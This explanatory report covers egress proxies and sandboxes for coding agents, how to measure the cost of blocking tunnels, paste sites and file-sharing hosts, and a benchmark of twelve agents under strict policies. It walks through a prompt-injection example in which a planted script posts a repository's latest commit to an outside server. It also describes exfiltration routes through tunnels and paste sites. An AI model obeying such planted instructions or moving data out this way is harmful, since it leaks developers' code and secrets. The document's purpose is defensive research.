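# What Coding Agents Lose When Tunnels, Paste Sites and File-Sharing Hosts Are Blocked

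## What are dual-use services, and how is a coding agent kept from them?

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs commands and reads the results in a loop until it finishes a task. To repair a failing test, it opens the relevant files, edits them, runs the test suite, reads the error messages and tries again. OpenAI, which makes the agent Codex, says agents now do jobs on their own that people used to do directly, such as reviewing repositories and operating development tools. Many of those jobs need the internet. The agent installs libraries and clones other people's code, and now and then it needs a dual-use service, which has ordinary uses in software work but can also carry data out or let outsiders in. Tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts are all dual-use. Data thieves use them too, and security teams often block them.

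The model itself only produces text. Software called the harness turns that text into commands, runs them and returns the output. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, describes an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness also contains the safety controls, which determine what runs freely, what needs approval and what the agent may not do at all. Harnesses vary widely in size and in their safety controls. Mini-SWE-Agent, a research system, has about 100 lines of code, one tool (a command shell) and no safety controls beyond limits on cost and steps. Codex combines written rules, a second model that reviews requests for approval, and isolation by the operating system. Researchers also use the term "evaluation harness" for different software, which runs a whole agent against a set of test tasks.

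A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, privileges and network hosts a program can use. It can surround a single shell command, a container or an entire virtual machine. Anthropic warns users of its agent, Claude Code, that the built-in sandbox restricts only shell commands, not the agent's file tools or MCP servers, the add-on programs that connect an agent to other services. A container or virtual machine around the whole agent restricts those too. Limits on files and on the network also depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out a developer's SSH keys, which grant access to servers, and that one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and regain network access.

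### Tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts

Exfiltration is sending data to a place its owner did not authorise. MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a public catalogue of attackers' methods called ATT&CK. Its general entry on the subject, *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), gives three reasons why attackers like ordinary web services: machines on the victim's network probably already talk to them, firewall rules may already let the traffic through, and encryption hides the contents.

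A tunnel gives a program on a private machine a public internet address. A laptop or container normally has no such address, so it can open connections to the outside but can't receive them. According to the security company Malware Patrol, a developer using a service such as ngrok, LocalXpose or Pinggy installs a small client program that links the machine to a public endpoint at the provider. Traffic that reaches the endpoint is then sent back along the link to the machine. A firewall that rejects only incoming connections does not stop this, because the client opened the connection from the inside.

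Developers often need a tunnel. Someone building a shop's checkout page, for example, may want the payment company's server to report each test payment to their development machine. The server does this with a webhook, a message sent automatically so that the receiver doesn't have to keep checking for updates. The server can send webhooks only to an address it can reach, and a tunnel gives the development machine such an address. A tunnel also lets a developer show a colleague an unfinished site, or test a web application online without reconfiguring the firewall or registering a domain name. Trend Micro's *How Cybercriminals Abuse Cloud Tunneling Services* describes this last use before covering criminal ones.

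Defenders worry about traffic in both directions. MITRE's *Protocol Tunneling* (2020) defines the technique as wrapping one network protocol inside another, which can evade filters or reach otherwise unreachable systems. The entry covers more than commercial tunnel services, but it names some of them. It reports that the criminal group Scattered Spider installed ngrok and Pinggy, and pointed a third tool at subdomains of trycloudflare.com. In a recorded breach of Mexican government systems, the attacker instructed Claude Code to connect to victims' machines through SSH tunnels. MITRE's *ngrok* (2023) classes ngrok as a legitimate tool, but ReliaQuest's *Protocol Tunneling* recommends blocking the domains that such tools use.

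**Paste sites** let anyone post text and share it by link, which takes one command from a shell. A developer may post a build log of several thousand lines and put the link in a bug report, pass a configuration file to a colleague, or read a snippet linked in a forum answer. The entry on text storage sites in MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2023) notes that developers commonly use them to share code. But the same command can also post a password file. Attackers also store malicious code on these sites for infected machines to fetch.

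**File-sharing hosts** store uploaded files and serve them by link. An agent might use one to download a research group's dataset or a crash dump too large for the bug tracker, or to send a finished installer to a tester. Thieves use them to move large amounts of stolen data. The ransomware group BlackByte sent victims' data to anonymfiles.com and file.io, and several other groups have used the storage site MEGA.

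Recorded abuse varies widely across these services. The cloud-storage entry of MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) lists 44 groups, campaigns and pieces of software, while the entry on paste sites lists none. Paste sites are still a risk, because a stolen password is short enough to fit in a paste, but the case for blocking them rests more on what they make possible than on recorded incidents. Many of the 44 used Dropbox, OneDrive or Google Drive, which plenty of companies could not block without stopping their own work. Dual-use services are also hard to separate from ordinary software development tools. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has a feature called gists that works like a paste site.

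### The path of a request through an egress proxy

MITRE's standard remedy for paste sites and file-sharing hosts is a web proxy that enforces a policy on outside connections. Such a program is called an egress proxy because all traffic leaving the sandbox, or egress, must pass through it. It allows or refuses each destination using an allowlist, which permits only the hosts it names, a denylist, which refuses only the hosts it names, or both.

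Suppose an agent decides to post a build log to a paste site with curl, a common command-line program for web requests. In Claude Code's sandbox on a Linux machine, as Anthropic documents it, the request goes like this:

1. The harness starts the command in a separate network space with no connection to the machine's own network. The only way out leads to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox. Environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) tell curl where the proxy is.
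2. Curl asks the proxy to open a connection to the paste site. The proxy learns the site's hostname at this point, and by default it never decrypts what follows.
3. The proxy checks the hostname against the allowed and denied domains. It always refuses a denied host. An allowed host passes, unless its name resolves only to local addresses such as the machine itself. If the host is on neither list, the command waits for a decision or, under the strict setting, gets an immediate refusal.
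4. On a refusal, curl fails and prints its standard message for a proxy that turns it away, "CONNECT tunnel failed, response 403". The number is the web's code for "forbidden", and "tunnel" here means only the connection through the proxy.
5. The harness adds the name of the denied host to the command's result. The agent reads that result as text, like any other output, and picks its next step.

An agent can learn why a request was refused only from the wording of the refusal. Anthropic's *Error reference* gives the label for the 403 in its cloud sessions as "host_not_allowed". The documentation for the Codex proxy, *network proxy*, lists more specific labels, with separate ones for a host that is missing from the allowlist, a host on the denylist and a forbidden type of request. People may see the refusal too. GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) explains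 that when the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request, the proposed change that a developer reviews.

Some failures give no hint that a policy caused them. A program that ignores the proxy variables tries to connect directly and gets an ordinary network error. On OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *Codex internet access not working*, a user's tests of a trading service failed with "ENETUNREACH", meaning network unreachable. Another user replied that requests from Node, the JavaScript runtime, have to use the proxy variable. An agent that reads such an error could easily conclude that the service is down, or start trying to fix code that works.

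Redirects can also make a download fail. In *Running Claude Code in a Network Sandbox*, Fedele had permitted a download site but still got a 403 error, because the site redirected the request to Amazon's S3 storage service, which the policy did not cover. One download may therefore require several permitted hosts, and the person writing the list may learn their names only from the errors.

A proxy also controls only the traffic that passes through it. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, so blocking a paste site for shell commands does not by itself block it for that tool. In cloud sessions, traffic from MCP connectors goes through Anthropic's servers and bypasses the session's allowlist, according to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*. Anyone studying what an agent loses when a service is blocked therefore has to check first that every route to it is blocked.

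### Why the destination matters

An agent may try to reach a bad destination even when neither the model nor the user intends harm. This can happen through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue. The issue includes a script described as causing a 404 error, with a request to run it and provide the output. The one-line script posts the latest commit (the most recent saved change to the code) to an outside server, httpbin.org.

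OpenAI describes the loss as the last commit message, but the git command in the script also prints the changed lines of code. The programmer Willison called it exfiltration of "your most recent commit", which covers both. The example is an illustration, not a recorded attack. According to the Chinese edition of the page, OpenAI's *智能体互联网访问*, the leak happens only if the agent follows the instruction, and a careful model might refuse.

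Everything in the example looks normal. Bug reports often contain a script and a request to run it, and an agent that could not use everyday tools like git and curl would be of little help. The only thing wrong with the command is where it sends the data. A proxy that blocks httpbin.org stops the leak whether or not the model is tricked, and this doesn't require judging anyone's intentions.

Httpbin.org is a harmless testing service that returns whatever it receives to the sender. In the example, it stands in for a server that the attacker controls. A real attacker needs a place to collect the stolen data, and paste sites and file-sharing hosts provide one, often free and without an account. A tunnel can carry the data to the attacker's own computer under a domain name that belongs to a respectable company. This is the main reason to single out these services from the other hosts an agent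 might contact.

Blocking dual-use services does not prevent every leak. Anthropic cautions that any sandbox that allows network egress can still leak data the agent can read. The attacker could just as well have used the planted text to direct the agent to paste the commit into a comment on GitHub, which the agent needs for its work.

### Downloading and uploading

Some legitimate uses of these services are downloads, such as fetching a dataset or reading a linked snippet, and others are uploads, such as posting a log or sharing an installer. Downloads can bring in malware or planted instructions, while uploads can leak secrets. Preventing exfiltration would ideally mean blocking uploads and still allowing downloads.

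An allowlist of hosts cannot let an agent download from a file-sharing host while stopping it from uploading there. For example, Fedele got a download working by adding Amazon's storage host to the list, but that host also holds the files of many unrelated customers, and MITRE records that Scattered Spider sent stolen data to S3 storage.

Every web request has a method. GET, HEAD and OPTIONS retrieve information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE send or change data. OpenAI lets users of Codex's cloud service restrict the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS. In the planted-instruction example, this restriction would block the leak even with httpbin.org on the allowlist, because the script uses POST.

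A request's HTTP method is only a rough guide to which way the data moves. Cloning a git repository over HTTPS is a download, but git uses a POST request to do it. A GET request can carry data out in its URL, which easily holds a password, though a large database would take a great many requests. The method is least useful for tunnels, because the client keeps one connection open and data flows through it both ways.

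Filtering by method also requires the proxy to decrypt traffic, because encryption hides the method. When Codex's proxy is set to allow only methods that ask for data, it blocks encrypted requests unless the user has turned on decryption. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt by default, so it cannot distinguish an agent reading a paste from one posting a password and must either allow both or block both.

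## How is the cost of a block calculated?

Blocking a service can make an agent fail tasks it would otherwise have solved, work more slowly, cost more to run, or wait for a person. Each of these effects needs its own measure, because an agent may keep its success rate and still cost far more to run.

### The measures

The change in success rate is the difference between two percentages, usually given in percentage points. An agent that solves 80% of tasks with a service available and 72% with it blocked has lost 8 percentage points. This is also a 10% relative loss, since 8 is a tenth of 80, so the measure used needs to be stated.

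A change in money spent is better expressed as a percentage: 100 × (cost with the block − cost without it) ÷ cost without it. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two units to compare twelve agents with and without a strict security policy. One unrestricted pass through its 89 tasks cost $13.28 with one agent and $46.20 with another, so an extra $5 would be a 38% rise for the first and an 11% rise for the second.

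The average cost per task can still understate the cost of a block when the success rate also falls. Suppose a block raises the average cost per task by 20%, from $1.00 to $1.20, and lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. The cost per solved task then rises by 60%, from $1.25 to $2.00.

Time and tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) are easiest to interpret in successful runs, because a failing run may quit early and use little of either, or may use up its whole time limit. When Davidovich and colleagues compared successful runs by the same agent on the same task, the policy added 13% to the time, 14% to the number of tool calls and 26% to the tokens. This comparison leaves out every task that the agent could no longer solve, so readers also need the success rate.

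An interruption occurs when the agent stops and waits for a person to answer. The number of interruptions matters, and so does the length of each wait, because a question asked at midnight may not be answered until nine in the morning.

A false block refuses a harmless and useful action. In one statistics task, the policy in the same experiment refused requests to CRAN, the main archive of packages for the programming language R, in 31 of 36 runs. The agents then tried one mirror after another until they found the package in a permitted repository. A false block can therefore waste time even when the agent gets what it needs. False blocks per 100 tasks is a better figure than the share of refusals that were false, because that share depends on how many attacks occurred during the count. Either figure requires a person to judge whether each request was harmless, which a proxy's log does not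 record.

### Running the same tasks twice

Researchers attribute any of these changes to the block by using a paired design, in which the same model in the same harness attempts the same tasks with and without the block. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists other conditions that must match, including the state of the repository, its dependencies, the time limits, the permissions and the scoring. Jarmak rejected one of their own designs because only one half of the experiment altered the repository before the agent saw it.

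Some tasks are harder than others under any conditions. Pairing removes most of this variation by comparing results task by task, so a smaller experiment can detect the same difference. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated how much smaller for 40 comparisons between language models on a public leaderboard. Ignoring the pairing typically made the required number of questions 2.15 times as large.

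Pairing does not remove the agent's own randomness. Jarmak cites an experiment with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, in which the success rate varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs even though nothing was deliberately changed. One run with a block and one without could easily differ by more than the block's effect, so each task needs several runs under each condition.

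In each pair of runs, the agent may solve the task both times, neither time, only without the block, or only with it. The last can happen by luck, or because the block kept the agent from taking a bad approach. The loss in success is the share of pairs solved only without the block minus the share solved only with it. Pairs with the same result both times count toward neither share.

### Exposure times drop

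Most tasks don't use a tunnel, paste site or file-sharing host, so the average loss from blocking one depends on how often agents need it and how much worse they perform without it.

Let q be exposure, the share of tasks in which the agent needs the blocked service. Let d be the drop in success among those tasks, and e the drop among all the others. The average loss is the weighted sum of the two drops:

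average loss = q × d + (1 − q) × e

If the block leaves the other tasks unaffected, e is zero and the formula shortens to:

average loss = q × d

For example, if q = 1% and d = 50 points, 100 out of 10,000 tasks need the service. Suppose the agent solves 80 of these with the service and 30 without it. It then loses 50 tasks out of 10,000, or 0.5 points. These numbers are invented and are not estimates for any real service.

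Companies that test changes to websites make the same calculation when only some visitors encounter the change. *Zero to Hero* (2021) describes the method, called trigger-dilute analysis, in which the experimenter estimates the effect among visitors who encountered the change, then multiplies it by the share of visitors who did. This works only if the experimenter knows which visitors encountered the change.

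The loss in success can never exceed q, because the drop cannot be larger than the success rate the agent started with. If agents need paste sites in 1% of tasks, blocking paste sites lowers the overall success rate by at most 1 point, even if agents fail all of those tasks without them. A particular group can lose much more than the average. A team that builds payment pages might need a tunnel in 20% of its tasks, and with the same 50-point drop, its success rate would fall by 10 points.

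The estimated total loss depends heavily on the assumption that other tasks are unaffected, because there are so many of them. In the illustration, a half-point drop across the other 99% of tasks would double the total loss. This could happen if the block also caught unintended hosts, or if a notice about the restrictions made the agent more cautious.

Proxy logs can show which runs the block could have affected. If the agent receives no notice of the block and the proxy refuses none of its requests, the run is effectively the same as one in the open environment, and any difference in the result is due to chance. A run in which the proxy refuses a request belongs with the tasks exposed to the block, even if nobody expected it to need the blocked service.

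The results of Davidovich and colleagues allow a rough test of the arithmetic, though their policy also restricted files and privileges. The policy broke the reference solution, the worked solution that comes with each task, on 32 of 82 solvable tasks. Success fell by 15.8 points on those 32, which accounts for a loss of 6.2 points over all 82 (32/82 × 15.8). The measured loss was 7.4 points. The remaining 1.2 came from the other 50 tasks, where success fell by 2.0 points, a change too small to tell from noise. Agents still met at least one policy refusal in 14.4% of runs on those 50 tasks.

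The average extra cost per task in dollars is also q times the extra cost of an exposed task. The percentage increase in total spending can be larger than the task share suggests, because exposed tasks may be more expensive than average. If they make up 1% of tasks but 3% of spending, doubling their cost raises total spending by 3%.

### Why a general benchmark misses the loss

A general benchmark may contain no tasks that need the blocked service. If 1% of ordinary work needs it, a benchmark of 89 tasks drawn at random from that work has a 41% chance of including no such tasks. In that case, even a hundred runs of the benchmark would accurately show no loss on those 89 tasks but miss the loss in the work they represent.

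A larger benchmark would include some exposed tasks, but noise from the unexposed ones would hide the block's effect on them. Website experiments have the same problem. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) compares analyses of all users with analyses of only those a change could reach, and finds that including everyone shrinks the measured effect and raises the variance.

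A standard formula gives the number of pairs needed to detect a difference in success:

n = (1.96√π + 0.84√(π − Δ²))² / Δ²

Here π is the share of pairs with differing outcomes, and Δ is the difference sought, both as proportions. The 1.96 keeps the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. *The POWER Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, credits the formula to Connor (1987). The formula is for McNemar's test, the usual test for paired pass-or-fail results.

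For the half-point loss in the illustration, Δ is 0.005. Suppose π is 0.10, which is what chance alone would produce if four tasks in five always came out the same way and the fifth was a coin flip. The two terms in the bracket are then 1.96 × 0.3162 = 0.6198 and 0.84 × 0.3162 = 0.2656, and the square of their sum is 0.78394. Dividing by Δ² (0.000025) gives 31,358 pairs, or about 31,400.

Each pair has two runs, so the experiment would take 62,716 runs. At 15 cents a task, the price of the cheapest agent that Davidovich and colleagues tested, it would cost about $9,400. A less consistent agent would require more pairs, twice as many if 20% of pairs differed.

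In a real example of similar scale from Kotawala, two language models differed by 0.46 points on a test with 10,042 questions, only about half the number needed to detect such a gap reliably. Very few agent benchmarks have close to 10,000 tasks, and an agent task takes much longer than a multiple-choice question.

If every task needs the service, 55% of pairs differ and the drop is 50 points, the two terms become 1.96 × 0.7416 = 1.4536 and 0.84 × 0.5477 = 0.4601. The square of their sum is 3.662, and dividing that by 0.25 gives 14.6, so 15 pairs are enough.

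| | General benchmark | Tasks that need the service |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with differing outcomes (π) | 10% | 55% |
| Solved only without the block | 5.25% | 52.5% |
| Solved only with the block | 4.75% | 2.5% |
| Difference (Δ) | 0.5 points | 50 points |
| Pairs needed | 31,358 | 15 |

The two middle rows explain the gap. Schepers, Brannath and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test*, point out that the test's power depends on how unevenly the differing pairs split. On the general benchmark, 52.5% of them go against the block, which is hard to distinguish from an even split. On the tasks that need the service, 95% go against it, so the effect is much easier to detect.

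The minimum of 15 pairs is slightly too low because the formula relies on an approximation that is poor for small samples. The exact version of the test cannot find a difference when five or fewer pairs differ, as Schepers and colleagues note. With 15 pairs, that will happen about 8% of the time, and the test has about a 76% chance of detecting the drop. With 16 pairs, that chance rises to 80%.

Detecting a drop also takes fewer pairs than estimating its size precisely. With 15 pairs, the margin of error around a 50-point drop is about 28 points, so the true drop could be 25 or 75 points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 116 pairs, which is still a small experiment.

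### Choosing tasks that need the service

A task can show the effect of a block only if the agent would have used the blocked service. Jarmak similarly argues that a task the agent completes without using a tool can't measure that tool's effect. One candidate task for Jarmak's benchmark passed every check made in advance, but in a trial the agent worked for 41 turns without calling the tool under study. Jarmak removed the task from the comparison because the agents with and without the tool had in effect received the same treatment.

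For a blocked service, this means running each candidate task first with open access and checking the proxy's log. A task stays in the experiment if the agent contacted the service. Jarmak adds that researchers should set the rule for dropping tasks before seeing any results, since they could otherwise drop tasks that contradict the conclusion they want.

An agent may use a service without needing it. For example, an agent asked to share a build log might post it to a paste site one day and attach it to the bug report the next, so blocking the paste site would do little harm. But if the agent is told to return a link to a particular paste site, it can't complete the task without that site, and its success rate on the task drops to zero. The measured drop across a set of tasks can therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to huge, depending on how many of the tasks have easy substitutes. For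 this reason, the mix of tasks has to resemble real use. Ideally, the researcher copies the mix from logs of what agents did when the service was open.

A single figure for the drop may also combine opposing effects. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) examined an agent that turns questions into database queries. Removing a tool took away both what the tool did and what it showed the agent about the database. In some conditions, these two losses had large, opposite effects that cancelled out, so removing the tool seemed to make no difference. In others, the tool looked indispensable even though a read-only substitute did better.

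Similarly, a file-sharing host both supplies files and accepts them. A third condition, which keeps the host blocked but puts copies of the needed files on the agent's disk, would show how much of the drop in success comes from missing files. If success returns to normal, the agent needed the files' contents, and a company could keep the block and supply the files another way.

### How often do agents use these services?

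Exposure has to be measured from records of ordinary work, because purpose-built tasks all need the service. A search found no published count of the hosts coding agents contact that includes tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts. One may exist, but the closest studies count something else.

Several studies describe what agents do in the shell, which is how they would most often reach tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, more than 45% of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, mostly for handling files and git. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) breaks shell calls down by command. On GAIA, a benchmark that relies heavily on looking things up, about a quarter of shell calls were to curl. Those calls could have gone to any host, so we can't tell from the count how much agents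 rely on a particular service.

A benchmark's reference solutions show which hosts its tasks were built around. Davidovich and colleagues found that 36 of their 89 reference solutions (40%) needed at least one internet host, and that those 36 used 30 different domains between them. The 40% covers exposure to the network as a whole, on tasks that people wrote as tests. Exposure to tunnels or paste sites in everyday work is bound to be much lower, but we can't tell from this figure how much lower.

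Firewall logs do record hosts. GitHub's *Daily Firewall Report* (2026), an automated summary of nine runs in one of the company's repositories up to 1 January, shows 104 of 413 requests refused, across 10 domains. GitHub's *Daily Security Observability Report* (2026) covers 46 runs in May, with 488 of 1,521 requests refused. It labels the destination of every refused request "unknown", so it can't be used to estimate exposure to a given service or to tell how many refusals were false blocks. Both summaries are too small and too specific to represent coding agents in general.

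They also count requests, while q is a share of tasks. The two can differ greatly because an agent often tries again after a refusal. In the experiment by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network refusals each. Dividing refused requests by all requests would give most of the weight to a few runs with many retries. The right count includes each task once, however many times the agent tried.

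The data needed for a proper count is already public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions from 363,624 tasks that developers gave to agents on GitHub, in 40,565 public repositories. The logs include failed sessions and record the agents' commands with their arguments and results. A researcher could search them for the domain names of tunnel services, paste sites and file-sharing hosts and count the tasks in which each kind appears. The paper does not report these counts.

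A count like this would miss any host that a script contacts without naming it on the command line, and would wrongly include commands that only search a file for a domain name. Nearly all the sessions come from Copilot, an agent that GitHub runs behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist by default. The logs would still record attempts to reach a blocked host, but the agent may stop trying after one refusal, and developers who know about the firewall may give it different work. The sessions also exclude private company projects, where developers might often need to test webhooks.

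### Combining the two estimates

The method is therefore to estimate d with paired runs on tasks that need the service, estimate q from usage logs, and multiply the two. Both numbers must refer to the same kind of task. If q counts every task in which an agent contacted a paste site, but d comes only from tasks that are impossible without one, the product will overstate the loss. The simplest safeguard is to take a random sample of the logged tasks that used the service and rebuild them for the experiment.

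The first estimate, q, is easy to get from logs. If 100 of 10,000 logged tasks used the service, q is 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points. If none did, q is very probably below 0.03%, and the block can barely lower the success rate on similar tasks.

Multiplying q (1%, from those 10,000 logged tasks) by d (50 points, from 116 pairs) gives an estimated loss of 0.5 points, plus or minus about 0.14. A general benchmark would need about 200,000 pairs to be as precise.

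## How much do agents lose in a locked-down environment?

No published experiment appears to have blocked only tunnels, paste sites and file-sharing hosts and measured what agents lost. The closest is a much broader test by Davidovich and colleagues, who put twelve agents under the kind of security policy a cautious company might apply to all its software. On the tasks that were still possible under the policy, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Some agents lost far more than others, and most of the loss came from a minority of the tasks.

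### The tasks, the agents and the three policies

The test system, Boundary-Bench, adds security restrictions to Terminal-Bench 2.1, an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The tasks include building a C compiler, running Windows 3.11 in an emulator and recovering lost changes in a git repository. Each task comes with a container image, a time limit, a reference solution and a verifier that automatically checks whether the agent solved it.

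Terminal-Bench 2.1 repaired 28 tasks from the previous version, according to its May release notes (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine tasks had relied on something on the internet that later changed, and eight had allowed too little time, memory or computing power for a sound approach to finish reliably. These repairs matter for an experiment on blocking because a task can fail in the same way whether a download has vanished or a proxy refuses it.

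Each of the twelve agents is a fixed combination of a model and a harness. Three OpenAI models ran in Codex, and four Anthropic models ran in Claude Code. xAI's Grok 4.5 ran in the company's own harness, Grok Build. Four models from Chinese companies (Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3) ran in Terminus-2, a research harness. Every agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies, for 9,612 scored runs.

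Each policy keeps the restrictions of the one before it and adds more:

- Under the open policy, the agent runs as root, the administrator account on a Linux machine. It can change any file and contact any host.
- Under the ordinary-user policy, the agent has no administrator rights and no way to get them, so it can't install software for the whole machine. The network stays open.
- Under the strict policy, the agent can also contact only 205 permitted domains. It can read files almost anywhere but write only to its working directories, temporary folders and a few folders for caches and settings. The system also closes the remaining ways for a program to gain privileges.

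The researchers call the strict policy "NIST-derived high", after a catalogue of security controls published by the American standards agency NIST. They don't claim the policy meets the agency's requirements.

The 205 domains are adapted from the default allowlist for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Most belong to code hosts, package archives and cloud providers. The list includes no tunnel services or dedicated paste sites, but it includes GitHub's gists and every address under amazonaws.com, which covers Amazon's S3 storage.

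The agents received no notice of the restrictions and discovered each one through an ordinary error: a 403 from the proxy, "read-only file system" when writing to a protected folder, or "operation not permitted" when attempting something that needs privileges. Claude Code's own sandbox gives more detail by reporting which host it denied. A company that described its policy in the agent's instructions might lose less than this experiment suggests, because the agent could avoid some dead ends. It might also lose more if the agent became too cautious. Nobody was available to grant exceptions during the runs, so the results don't include time spent waiting for approval.

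### Checks before each run

The experiment understates the loss if a restriction silently fails and leaves the agent with open access, and overstates it if a restriction blocks more than it should. Boundary-Bench therefore runs a set of probes in each new sandbox before the agent starts.

Some probes attempt each forbidden operation directly and confirm that it fails. Others try to get around the policy by opening a shell inside another shell, connecting to an IP address instead of a domain name, using an unusual port, or starting a second program. A third set confirms that permitted operations still work. If any required probe fails, the system discards the sandbox and starts a new one. The probes don't use any of the agent's time, and they delete their files before the agent starts.

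Problems can also arise during a run, such as an outage at the model provider. The researchers repeated such runs until they had three valid ones for each agent, task and policy, but they never repeated a run that had already received a score, so they could not replace a disappointing result with a better one.

### Losses by agent

All twelve agents solved fewer tasks and cost more under the strict policy than under the open one. The table shows six of them. The last two columns leave out seven tasks that the strict policy made impossible.

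| Agent | Success, open → strict | Change in success | Change in cost | Change in success, 82 tasks | Change in cost, 82 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | −7.1 points | +167.3% | −2.4 points | +68% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | −9.7 points | +29% | −3.2 points | +24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% → 67.8% | −11.2 points | +19% | −4.0 points | +11% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% → 54.7% | −17.6 points | +47% | −12.2 points | +20% |
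| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | −18.0 points | +16.0% | −12.2 points | +9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | −18.3 points | +21.4% | −13.5 points | +20% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least of all twelve agents, but its cost rose by far the most. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest increase in cost and nearly the largest drop in success rate.

Luna's cost rose only 16.0% under the strict policy, but its cost per solved task rose 55%, from about 21 cents under the open policy to 32 cents. Grok 4.5's cost per solved task nearly tripled, from 63 cents to $1.85. Luna was still cheaper under either policy, though it solved far fewer tasks.

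The seven impossible tasks account for 60% of Grok 4.5's extra spending under the strict policy. In an average pass through the benchmark, it spent $1.28 on them under the open policy and $47.85 under the strict one, compared with only $7.21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Recognising and reporting impossible tasks early would avoid most of this waste, as would a spending limit on each task.

With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little. Four of the twelve agents scored 0.4 to 1.9 points higher under the strict policy than under the ordinary-user policy, although the strict one only adds restrictions. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which reports the 60,000-run experiment that Jarmak cites, helps explain such results. Runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text, and these early differences grow into different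 strategies. Success rates varied noticeably from run to run even at the setting meant to make a model's output as predictable as possible.

Claude Sonnet 5's loss of 18.3 points is therefore indistinguishable from Luna's loss of 18.0. The 11-point gap between Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5 is probably real, because it is much larger than the variation between their repeated passes. Davidovich and colleagues present the results as a spread rather than ranking the agents.

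A difference between two agents may come from the harness as well as the model. To separate the two, the researchers ran Grok 4.5 and Luna in each other's harness. In Codex, Grok 4.5's success rate fell from 76.8% to 62.9% under the strict policy, a loss of 13.9 points compared with 7.1 in Grok Build, and its costs roughly doubled. Grok 4.5's small loss of success therefore depended on its harness, but its costs were high in both.

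In Grok Build, Luna solved only 34.5% of the tasks with open access and 25.5% under the strict policy. This 9-point drop is half the size of Luna's drop in Codex, but in both harnesses it lost about a quarter of its successes. Its spending in Grok Build also fell by 20% under the strict policy, so a lower bill can be a sign that an agent is getting less done.

### Why some tasks suffered and others didn't

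Before interpreting the agents' results, the researchers ran each task's reference solution under the strict policy. It still worked on 50 of the 89 tasks. They then tried to write new solutions to the other 39 that stayed within the rules, and succeeded on 32. The remaining seven tasks are foreclosed, meaning that no permitted sequence of actions can complete them.

Some of the 32 tasks needed only a small change. The reference solution for one log-analysis task began by installing standard text tools from a blocked Debian server. The task didn't require them, so the new solution skipped that step. Another solution failed because git looked for the user's name in the administrator's home folder, and using a different folder fixed it.

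Others needed serious engineering. One task requires a web server that publishes a site whenever someone pushes changes to a git repository over SSH, a protocol for logging in to other machines. The reference solution creates a new user account and runs the standard SSH service as root, but the strict policy allows neither. The replacement installs everything in the working folder and uses a custom SSH server that accepts the expected login without a matching account on the machine. An agent has to find such a workaround within the time limit, without knowing whether one exists.

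Six of the seven foreclosed tasks require the agent to write to a protected location. Two involve installing a program in a particular system folder, two involve installing Python packages for the whole machine, and two involve putting settings or logs in system folders. The seventh requires a file from a blocked host.

The strict policy barely affected tasks in the first group, but caused a large loss in the second:

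| Tasks | Success, open | Success, strict | Average cost multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 |
| 32 that needed a new solution | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 |

The two groups had similar success rates under the open policy, so the second group wasn't simply harder to begin with. Its 32 tasks accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. When agents still solved one of these tasks, they took 36% more time and used 70% more tokens than in their successful runs with open access. On the other 50 tasks, neither time nor token use increased measurably.

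The cost multipliers average the increase for every agent on every task, so a task that goes from 2 cents to 6 counts as much as one that goes from $2 to $6. The total cost rose less, by 23%. Running all twelve agents once through the 82 solvable tasks cost $918 under the open policy and $1,125 under the strict one. These totals are more useful for setting a budget, though the multipliers better describe what happens to a typical task.

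Across all 89 tasks, the twelve agents lost about 14 points on average, and the seven foreclosed tasks account for about 6 of those. Better agents could not recover these 6 points unless the policy or the tasks changed. The average loss of 7.4 points on the other 82 tasks is a better measure of how well agents cope with restrictions. This figure also uses corrected verifiers for five tasks, because some of the original verifiers rejected valid work.

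Sorting tasks this way lets a company estimate how a planned policy would affect agents before paying for any agent runs. It can run known solutions under the policy and see which ones break. Everyday work doesn't come with reference solutions, but a company could use the build scripts and installation steps from finished projects instead. The test is imperfect because an agent may take a different route from the known solution, so it may run into restrictions the solution avoids or avoid ones that break the solution.

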